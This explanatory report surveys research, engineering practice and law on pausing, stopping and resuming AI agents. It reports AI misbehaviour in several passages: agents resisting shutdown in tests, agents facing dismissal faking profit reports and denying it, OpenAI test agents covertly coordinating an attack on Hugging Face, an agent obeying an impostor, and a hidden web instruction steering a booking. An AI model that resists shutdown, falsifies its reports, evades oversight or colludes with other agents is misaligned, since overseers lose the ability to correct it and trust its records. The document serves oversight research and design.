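*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents can also learn from each other's interruptions. In the paper's example, Adam and Bob ride in separate self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Bob's car behind Adam's. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. Adam's controls still work, but he is afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road.

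The original definition compares an agent with the best possible policy, but when several agents are learning, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace that comparison with two conditions. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every state infinitely often. Second, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the way the estimates change must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

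Agents that observe everyone's actions meet these conditions if they use a suitable learning rule such as Q-learning, but agents that see only their own actions may not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. If an operator keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that 0 is a bad choice, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and having them discard those steps. The fix assumes that interruptions can depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome. Real overseers will often violate this assumption. Alice, for example, is likely to interrupt because she sees an outcome she dislikes. If a developer removed every interrupted run from the training data, the agent might never learn that those runs were going badly.

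### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to change the agent's goal so that it gains nothing from preventing or causing an interruption. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Such an agent tolerates or assists changes and shutdown, doesn't manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it. For the simpler case of a shutdown button, they set out five criteria:

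1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it will give up some utility to get the button pressed, and may do something alarming to make that happen. A value of 10 makes the agent indifferent, but only until its prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and would then lose much more by shutting down.

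Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the switch. In Soares and colleagues' version, the designer adds a correction to the utility of shutting down, which depends on the agent's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[normal utility | button not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | button pressed, a]

Pressing the button and not pressing it now have equal expected value whatever the agent does, so the agent won't accept even a tiny loss to change the chance of a press. Before the button can be pressed, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it.

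That certainty causes two failures. In the first, an agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept any inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because it acts as if no such command will ever come. This violates the fourth criterion and could matter for any agent that hands work to sub-agents.

The second failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press would be 10, and the correction would make a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although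 this doesn't make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this, but they consider the building-site failure harder to fix.

The method extends fairly naturally to pauses. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the corresponding problem as building an AI that will safely stop and "suspend itself to disk" when a button is pressed. In the earlier illustration, the correction for a 30-step pause would be 0.21R, or 0.52R if the agent had only a 50% chance of resuming. But the two failures also apply to pauses. A travel agent might arrange for Alice to pause it whenever the hotel search went badly, and it would spend no effort on notes for a pause it treats as impossible.

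Someone also has to define what counts as a proper stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent stopped partway through constructing a building should release its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or dismantle what it has built, which could take days. The same choice arises when pausing an agent, and the suspend methods of BDI agents are one way to handle it.

### Treating an order as evidence

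An agent that isn't sure what people want may have a reason to let them stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes this as the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. If a person tells the agent to stop, that is evidence that continuing would turn out badly.

Suppose Alice's agent estimates that a booking has an 80% chance of being right, which is worth 10, and a 20% chance of being wrong, which is worth −20. Booking straight away has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent lets Alice review the booking and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent gains by leaving her in control.

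This incentive weakens if Alice makes mistakes. If she blocks every wrong booking but also 10% of the right ones, and p is the agent's confidence that a booking is right, letting her decide is worth 9p and acting alone is worth 30p − 20. The agent therefore does better alone once p exceeds about 95%. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can also reduce the agent's incentive to wait.

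Soares and colleagues object that uncertainty won't help if the programmers have made a mistake in how the agent learns what people want. They imagine an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would be willing to learn more about drugs but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Pauses suit this approach well, because they give a person time to look at the plan and, if nothing is wrong, disrupt the task less than a shutdown would. But many pauses have nothing to do with the quality of the plan. Alice pauses the trip because her laptop has died, not because she objects to the hotel. The agent will accept that pause only if its objective includes what she wants now, and not just whether the trip is a good idea. A nightly maintenance pause gives the agent even less information about the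 task.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* tries to remove the agent's preference about when it shuts down while leaving its other preferences intact. Ordinary indifference won't do this. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that makes $2 to an equally long run that makes $1. If it is indifferent between a short run and the $1 long run, it must prefer the $2 long run to the short one, so it will sometimes have a reason to delay its shutdown.

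Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferential gaps, meaning that it has no preference between two options even when one is made slightly better. For example, someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown probably still can't choose if one of them pays an extra dollar. Thornley's proposed agents have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but not between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown.

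Say an agent earns $10 in its first hour and, if it is still running, $10 in its second. Resisting shutdown costs $1 but makes a second hour much more likely:

| Choice | Shut down after one hour | Shut down after two hours | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | $10 (90% chance) | $20 (10% chance) | $11 |
| Resist | $9 (10% chance) | $19 (90% chance) | $18 |

An agent that maximises average earnings resists shutdown. Thornley's agent doesn't, because it compares the choices one length at a time, and allowing shutdown earns a dollar more at each length. The argument requires that the agent always give up at least a little by resisting, which Thornley thinks people can arrange.

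To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In situations unlike those in training, the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down.

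Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes agents less useful. In one game, an agent has two steps to collect coins on a small grid, or five if it moves onto a button. An ordinary agent extends the game to collect more coins, but a neutral one chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long game offers. If the short game yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, it would collect about 50 on average. Thorstad compares this to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that refusing makes jail more likely. This drawback would matter for an AI travel agent that had to renew its own session to finish a booking. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues are aware of it.

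The proposal may also fail to keep an agent from resisting a pause. Suppose an agent will shut down at hour 100 regardless, and somebody wants to pause it for 30 of those hours. The trajectories with and without the pause are the same length, so the agent is free to prefer the one with more working time, and it may give something up to avoid the pause. Developers could instead measure length in hours of operation or treat each pause as the end of a trajectory, but the second choice might leave the agent indifferent to what happens after it resumes. Thornley also distinguishes an agent that people can shut down from a fully corrigible one, which would let people modify it as well. The proposal therefore doesn't by itself cover a pause during which overseers edit the plan.

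### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi argues that the trouble comes from giving the agent a single reward to maximise. The proof concerns a class of environments with three features:

- An action that switches the agent off for good, after which it earns nothing.
- An action that lets the agent tamper with its reward, which then stays at more than twice the highest normal amount.
- Catastrophic states that still earn the agent a positive reward.

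No single reward function, discounted and summed over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across this class. Intuitively, the agent gets more reward from a catastrophe than from being off, and even more from tampering.

This result assumes that the reward is already wrong about catastrophes and that the agent can tamper with the reward. It doesn't show that every reward leads to resistance in every environment.

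Nayebi addresses this by scoring the agent separately on deference to people, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The weights decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that success at the task can't outweigh a safety failure. For example, if the task score ranges from −1 to 1, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 can satisfy the conditions. The agent loses 20 points on deference if it acts without waiting for a person, and it can regain at most 19 from truthfulness, low impact and the task together.

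Nayebi proves that in a one-step game where the agent can act, wait for a person or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait when it can. The theory allows for errors in learning the scores, and a further theorem extends it to many steps and to agents that create other agents. With the weights above and a total error of 0.01 in scoring and planning, the chance of failure in one step is at most about 3%, which would be uncomfortably high for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

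The five scores still add up to a single reward, but the designer rewards deference explicitly and ensures that it outweighs the other scores. However, an agent that always waits for approval gives up much of the independence that makes it useful. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are separate properties, so an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm if the person makes bad decisions.

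The agent in the one-step game pauses before acting, but the person can then only let it proceed or switch it off. The person can't stop the agent halfway through a plan, change the plan and let the agent continue, so a developer would have to add those moves to the game and check that the proof still worked.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes two related proposals. Benavoli and colleagues would make the penalty for evading shutdown infinitely larger than any gain from the task, but this works only if the surrounding systems can bring everything to a safe state when the agent stops. Conitzer would build an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend a similar idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, partly because an agent that escaped human control would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. They recognise that such an agent could manipulate people into switching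 it off, but argue that this isn't very serious. Such an agent seems poorly suited to work that has to be paused and resumed, since it would have little reason to resume.

### How strong is the case for expecting resistance?

Thorstad doubts that the arguments that agents will resist shutdown show as much as their proponents suggest. Staying on helps with many individual goals, but an agent may also have goals that conflict with staying on, such as respecting what people want. We therefore can't conclude that the agent will resist without assumptions about all of its goals and their relative weights.

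According to Thorstad, the formal results have a similar gap because they describe what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once asked.

Another formal argument, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, including goals that differ greatly in new situations. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise better than that. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one.

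These are good objections to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but they rely on assumptions. The dog obeys because somebody trained it or because it cares what its owner wants, and a developer has to make the same true of an agent. Thorstad also focuses on whether people could shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. In that case, the order to stop would contain a warning that should make any agent with decent goals comply. An order to pause a hotel booking contains no such warning, so the agent has to treat the order itself as a reason to stop.

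The experimental evidence is also mixed. Some current agents resist shutdown in tests, and *SurvAIval* (2026) finds that they may do so for their own continuation, for the task, or for people who depend on them. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist in some situations, but considers this weak evidence about what they would do in a catastrophe. In ordinary work, resistance can do harm without being catastrophic, as when an agent finishes one more payment after Alice tells it to stop.

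Developers also train models directly to accept oversight. In the January 2026 constitution it uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Unlike most of the formal proposals, this principle applies as naturally to a pause or a change of plan as to a shutdown, because all three are forms of oversight.

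It doesn't come with a proof, however. Soares and colleagues warn against adding a penalty for resistance to an agent that still has a reason to resist, because the agent may look for ways around it. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Training may instead change what the agent cares about, but developers can't easily tell whether it has done that or only added a penalty. This is one reason to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends. The training should also include the pauses that an agent has most reason to resist, such as those just before a deadline, those that may never end, and those in which someone intends to change its goal.

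## Giving people control over pausing and resuming

Somebody must decide when to pause an agent and when to let it continue, even if the agent never resists. A person who knows that the agent can resume easily can pause it on a much weaker suspicion.

### When to stop

Suppose Alice's employer has an agent that books travel for a whole team. Her manager suspects that it is about to make $10,000 of non-refundable bookings for the wrong week. Let q be the chance that this is true, H the cost of the mistake, and S the cost of stopping the agent. Letting it continue costs qH on average, so the manager should stop it when

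qH > S, or q > S/H

If the agent can't resume, stopping it means paying $600 to redo its work. Stopping then makes sense when the chance that it prevents a $10,000 mistake exceeds 600/10,000, or 6%. If the agent can resume where it left off, a pause might cost only $25, mostly for the manager's time, and the threshold falls to 0.25%. A manager who always paused at 0.25% would pause an average of 400 runs for each mistake prevented, and those pauses would cost 400 × $25 = $10,000, the same as the mistake.

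The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **The stop works.** It arrives in time and prevents the whole loss.
- **The pause does no harm of its own.** This may be false even for travel, since fares can rise. *The Law of Stop* gives the more serious example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process holds in check.
- **Only the average cost matters.** A small firm that couldn't survive a $10,000 loss should stop sooner.
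- **The manager gets one chance to decide.** If better information will arrive before the agent pays, it may be worth waiting.
- **Resuming works.** If one pause in ten ended in a $600 restart, the average pause would cost $85 and the threshold would be 0.85%.
- **The manager's review finds the mistake.**

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the review misses a fraction m of real mistakes. If the manager finds the mistake, the agent starts again at a cost of $600. If not, the company loses $10,000. A pause then costs 25 + q(600(1 − m) + 10,000m) on average. The manager could instead let the agent continue, or discard its work at once and start again for $600, which for simplicity removes the danger. Pausing is the cheapest of the three in these ranges:

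| Real mistakes the review misses | Pause if the chance of a mistake is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.27% and 96% |
| 10% | 0.30% and 37% |
| 50% | 0.53% and 11% |

A poor review has little effect on when to pause but a large effect on when to abandon the saved work. A manager who is fairly sure something is wrong shouldn't treat a quick look at the plan as conclusive.

Early warnings are also more useful when pausing is cheap. According to *The Law of Stop*, agents in realistic settings often go wrong gradually, through a series of steps that each look sensible. In one study, a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. If every stop meant a $600 restart, the manager would have to ignore any warning that implied less than a 6% chance of harm.

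But frequent pauses use up people's attention. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, describe "approval fatigue", in which people get used to confirmation prompts and approve them without looking closely. A manager who found nothing wrong in the first 399 reviews may not do the 400th carefully.

### Who may pause and who may resume

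In this example, mistakenly pausing the agent costs $25, but mistakenly resuming it could cost $10,000. So it makes sense to let many people pause an agent but only a few resume it.

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez compares agents with older machines that have emergency stops. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. But if an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account, the child can't stop it. Perez proposes that equipment under an agent's control have a manual stop that anyone can use.

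People also need to know that the pause button exists. In February 2026, an escalator near Boston caught a man's clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents aren't enough to show that the campaign caused the faster response.

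Remote commands need more protection, because the sender may be an impostor. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A pause command should only halt the task, so that an impostor who gets past the identity check can cause nothing worse than a delay. A delay could still make Alice miss the registration deadline, so the harness should tell her about every pause.

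If pauses are expensive, a developer could let more people request a pause than can order one. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend shutting down a unit, and to let the operator in charge of that unit order the shutdown.

Software may need the power to pause agents too. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving it to automated safety systems because they can react faster than people. In markets where many agents trade with each other, automatic circuit breakers would respond in tiers, from limiting one agent's requests to pausing all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the problem had been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained.

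Bengio and colleagues find that major agent platforms have converged on a rule for consequential actions. The agent pauses, presents structured information to a person, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. When a person orders a pause, there should be a similar record of who ordered it, why, what must be true before the agent continues, and who may decide that this condition is met. Alice can resume the trip if she paused it to think about dates, but she shouldn't be able to if her employer's security team paused it over a suspicious payment request. If both have paused it, the agent should wait until both agree to continue.

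The record also needs a rule for what happens if nobody decides. If the agent resumed automatically after 24 hours, a manager on holiday would in effect have approved the plan. It would be safer for the agent to stay paused, send reminders, and eventually ask someone to abort the task.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

Rules about who may resume an agent don't work if the agent can resume itself, so Bengio and colleagues want stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. They cite a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails. The IMDA recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, software that manages the agent and that the agent can't tamper with.

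An instruction in the prompt doesn't provide this protection. Perez cites experiments in which most models became more likely to resist shutdown when researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. The harness offers firmer control because it can refuse to send a payment that the model requests.

The agent also shouldn't hold anything that would let it start another copy of itself. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, code written by the model ran in the same container that held access tokens. An attacker who obtained the tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to them. Anthropic fixed this by keeping tokens where the sandbox can't reach them. For some tools, the tokens are stored in a vault, and a separate program uses them on the agent's behalf. For the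 same reason, a developer shouldn't give the agent access to the command that wakes a paused session or to the record that marks the session as paused.

### What the overseer sees and may edit

To decide whether to resume the trip, Alice needs to see the completed steps with evidence for each, any request whose outcome is unknown, the remaining steps, and what has changed since the pause. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposed standard, the Minimal Explanation Packet, that covers part of this. It includes a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and indicators of whether the agent followed policy.

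Alice should be able to change what the agent will do, but not the record of what it has done. She can raise the hotel limit, remove a step or change the dates. If she could also untick "flight paid", the agent might buy the flight again. To correct a wrong entry, she should add a new one that refers to it.

Existing tools mostly let people edit one action at a time. LangChain lets a person approve, edit or reject each proposed tool call, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who can change the details or add context. Editing a whole plan is riskier because later steps may depend on the one that changed. If Alice moves the flight by a day, the harness should flag that the hotel nights may need to change.

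An edit to the plan also needs to update any related limits the harness enforces. If the manager lowers the budget, the harness should lower the payment limit to match. Otherwise only the plan's text changes, and the model may overlook the new budget or doubt it, as models often did when researchers changed a problem while the models were reasoning about it.

The saved plan is limited as evidence because it shows the recorded steps, not necessarily the model's reasons for them. Research by Anthropic that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its underlying reasoning. For example, the plan might list closeness to the venue as the reason for choosing a hotel, when the agent actually chose it because of an instruction to AI agents hidden on the hotel's website. Alice can check the distance, but confirming it doesn't rule out the hidden instruction.

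The record may also be false. In one experiment that Perez describes, financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data, and denied it when confronted. The harness should therefore keep its own log of tool calls where the agent can't edit it, and the overseer should confirm important entries with the bank or the airline. The overseer can then verify what the agent did, such as paying $500 for a flight, but not what it would have done next.

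### When approvals expire

After a long pause, an agent may still hold permissions that its owner has forgotten. Each approval should name its step, apply only once, and have a spending limit and an expiry date. It should lapse if someone edits the step. For example, Alice's approval of a $180 room wouldn't cover a $260 room that her colleague adds to the plan a week later.

Some proposals for controlling AI hardware would have processors stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Perez points out that this reverses the usual default, in which a system runs until somebody stops it, but that its effectiveness depends on how well people decide whether to renew. An agent's permission to spend money could similarly expire at the end of the day. If nobody renewed it, the agent could still compare hotels but couldn't book one.

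Renewing every permission after every pause would bring back approval fatigue. A framework from the IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user set. A resumed agent could ask again only in those cases. After a three-week pause, it would need new approval to pay for the hotel but not to reread the quotes.

### Stop orders and automatic restarts

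The features that help an agent recover from a crash can also restart it after someone deliberately stops it. For example, if an operator tried to stop an agent in Anthropic's hosted service by killing its container or harness, the service could restart the agent as it would after a crash.

After Alice halts her trip, any of these could revive it:

- a timer for checking fares at 9 a.m.
- a retry that is waiting for the hotel's website to come back
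- a reconsideration condition, such as the laptop's arrival
- an email from the airline that triggers the next step
- a program that restarts unfinished jobs whenever the server reboots

The stop order therefore has to outlast the process that receives it. A harness could carry it out as follows:

1. Write "halted by Alice", with the time and reason, to a store that the agent can't change.
2. Block the task's payments, messages and other external actions, and refuse to start new subagents.
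3. Cancel its timers, queued retries and scheduled jobs.
4. Stop its running processes and subagents, and wait for each to confirm.
5. List any requests already sent whose outcome is unknown.
6. At every later restart, read the halt record first and leave the task halted.

If the harness killed the process before writing the record, another program might restart the process in between. The harness needs to both write the record and cancel the timers, because a timer may run on another company's system that never reads the record, and the harness may miss a timer when cancelling them.

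A small gap remains because a process might read the record just before Alice's order arrives, find nothing, and send a payment just after. To narrow this gap, the component that sends payments should check the record itself right before sending each one. Then only requests already on their way can still go through, and Alice can see those in the list from step 5.

Once Alice has resumed the trip, a forgotten timer may also start the old work alongside the new. Version numbers for each run, like those in RETIRE, would let the harness reject the old work.

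The harness should also distinguish pauses that Alice orders from pauses that the agent chooses. If the agent pauses the trip to buy a laptop, the trip can resume automatically when the laptop arrives. If Alice ordered the pause, the harness should only ask whether she wants to continue when the laptop arrives. BDI agents don't make this distinction by default, so the developer has to add a check for human orders.

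### Reaching subagents

Suppose Alice's agent has handed the hotel search to a subagent, which has asked another company's booking agent for help. If Alice halts only the first agent, the other two may carry on. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that reliably track every sub-process an agent starts or delegates. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for coherent oversight of the whole chain to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. But they leave for future work the question of how to end subagents and background tasks when an agent is retired.

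Even one agent runs across several systems, often under the control of different companies. Perez lists six places to halt it, none of which stops everything:

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Access to a tool | Company using the agent | The harness may retry, or use a different tool |
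| The server running the harness | That company or its cloud provider | The harness can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The harness keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Current export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Logs may be corrupted, and external effects remain |

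Short-lived permissions can limit what a subagent does if a stop order never reaches it. Suppose every subagent has to renew its access every five minutes, and a stop order blocks renewals. An unreachable subagent loses access after 2.5 minutes on average, and after five at most. But if subagents can issue five-minute permissions to subagents of their own, a chain of three could keep working for up to 15 minutes, because each could issue a permission just before its own ran out. A rule that no permission can outlast the one it came from brings the maximum back to five minutes.

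The harness should report what happened to each subagent, such as "seven stopped, one not responding". If it reports only "stop request sent", Alice can't tell that she still has a problem.

A list of delegated tasks won't include any cooperation that the agents arranged themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep separate. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez concludes that the channel agents use to communicate is another place to intervene.

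### Binding rules and expert advice

The best-known legal requirement for a stop control is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the AI Act. The amendment postponed the high-risk obligations and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October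 2026). One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. An assistant that books travel probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 is unlikely to help Alice even after the rules apply.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws provide for stopping a system in operation, while the others mostly act on a service or its use. The binding rules compare with the expert proposals as follows:

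| Text | Status | Stopping | Resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers must build in a way to interrupt a high-risk system | No rule |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Binding, same dates | Companies using a high-risk system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk | No rule |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Binding | Government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No rule |
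| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Binding since March 2026 | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can order a suspension | No rule on who may restart it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Expert advice | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and it can't tamper with the controls | Only after an explicit, recorded decision |
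| Tomašev and colleagues | Research proposal | Authorised overseers can stop single actions or whole runs | Safe procedures for resuming if the stop proves unwarranted |
| *The Law of Stop* | Legal proposal | Whoever controls each place where an agent can be halted must maintain the ability to halt it | Emergency orders must state the conditions for resuming and who may certify them |

The binding rules have gaps even on stopping. The AI Act doesn't define a "safe state". For an agent that books travel, a reasonable definition would be that every payment has a known outcome, nothing is waiting to restart the task, and the record is complete. The Act also requires companies to notify each other and the authorities about risks, but none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped. The United States has no federal law that gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. The AI Kill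 Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create that power, but it sets no conditions for resuming.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of them, a stop was possible but didn't happen, and in 506 of those the main thing missing was legal authority. For agents and physical harms, the main thing missing was usually the technical ability to stop the system. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails in general, because incidents prevented by an early stop never enter the database.

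Perez proposes that government stop orders expire after a short period unless officials renew them. This protects companies from orders that officials forget about. A user's pause, however, needs to last by default until someone ends it, because if it expired, the agent would resume without anyone deciding it should.

Another proposal would help with ordinary pauses. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the $10,000 of travel bookings became final only after an hour, the manager could still prevent the loss with a $25 pause during that time.

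## Testing interruption and resumption

Most agent benchmarks give an agent one task from a clean start and score the result. A high score doesn't show that the agent can stop halfway, survive a crash or come back to the task later, so developers have to test these abilities separately.

### A 36-case test plan

A tester can interrupt each of the six steps of Alice's trip at three points, then restart the agent either in one process or in two at once. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 cases, in which the agent should respond as follows:

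| Point of interruption | One process resumes | Two processes resume at once |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the request | It carries out the step | One carries out the step, and the other refuses |
| After the effect, before the record | It finds out what happened and moves on | One finds out and moves on, and the other refuses |
| After the record | It reads the record and moves on | One moves on, and the other refuses |

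In all six cases for step 3, the airline's log should end up with exactly one $500 payment.

The test needs simulated services, partly so that nobody buys 36 flights, and partly so that the tester can stop the agent at the exact moment the airline takes the money. Each case then runs as follows:

1. Start fresh copies of the agent and the services, with the earlier steps complete.
2. Kill the agent at the chosen point, and confirm from the logs that it died there.
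3. Start one or two new processes without giving them any help.
4. Let the trip finish, and count the effects in the services' own logs.
5. Repeat the case with a naive agent that simply redoes the interrupted step.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends confirming that the kill happened, withholding help and including a naive agent. Confirmation matters because, without proof that the service's reply had been lost or delayed, Xu had to classify 500 trials on each of two platforms as unknown. Xu then ran a separate set of trials with a receipt confirming each fault.

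Running the naive agent shows whether a test case can detect a problem at all. When replies went missing in Xu's later trials, the naive versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but they didn't repeat any changes to a case's stage because the service rejected the second attempt. Step 1 of Alice's trip may hide the problem in the same way, since her employer bars a second authorisation request while one is outstanding. An agent that passes a test of that step may still pay for two flights.

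*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises crashing the same run more than once, because the first restart may go better than later ones. It recommends testing the recovery code itself too. For example, a tester could kill the agent while it is asking the airline about the payment.

With a single process, every case has a correct way to continue, so the cases don't test whether the agent refuses when it should. The tester should add versions in which the authorisation has lapsed, Alice has halted the trip, or nobody can tell whether a payment went through.

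### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time to stop | Time from Alice's order to the last new request that reaches any service |
| Work repeated | Actions, tokens and minutes spent redoing completed work |
| Effects duplicated | Steps with more than one effect in a service's log |
| Effects lost | Steps that the agent reports as done but that left no effect |
| Outcomes unknown | Steps where the agent can't tell whether the effect happened |
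| Correct refusals | Share of cases where the agent should refuse and does, alongside the share where it refuses wrongly |
| Final success | Success rate compared with uninterrupted runs of the same task |

To measure the time to stop, the tester has to send a stop order instead of causing a crash. Timing the stop at the services avoids relying on the harness's own report, which can be wrong, as Joshi's "aborted" command showed. A restarted process may run without making progress, so it is better to measure recovery time from the last step completed before the crash to the first one completed after it.

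Final success can't replace the other measures because, as *Async-RBench* (2026) points out, an agent can pass the final checks despite repeating a side effect. The success rate on interrupted tasks also means little without the rate on uninterrupted ones. An agent that finishes 60% of interrupted trips handles interruptions well if it finishes 62% of uninterrupted trips, but badly if it finishes 95% of them.

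Several benchmarks use matched runs. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs runs with and without a fault. The fault occurs after a change has happened but before the agent gets the acknowledgement. *ContinuityBench* runs a task without interruption, then runs it again with interruptions at controlled points and varies how much information the resuming agent receives.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent resumes correctly ten times out of ten. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

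p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Clean runs, with no failures | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails a quarter of the time could therefore still produce ten clean runs. One clean pass through the 36 cases bounds their average failure rate at about 8%, but gives very little information about any single case. Bounding every case's failure rate at 1% would take about 10,800 clean runs.

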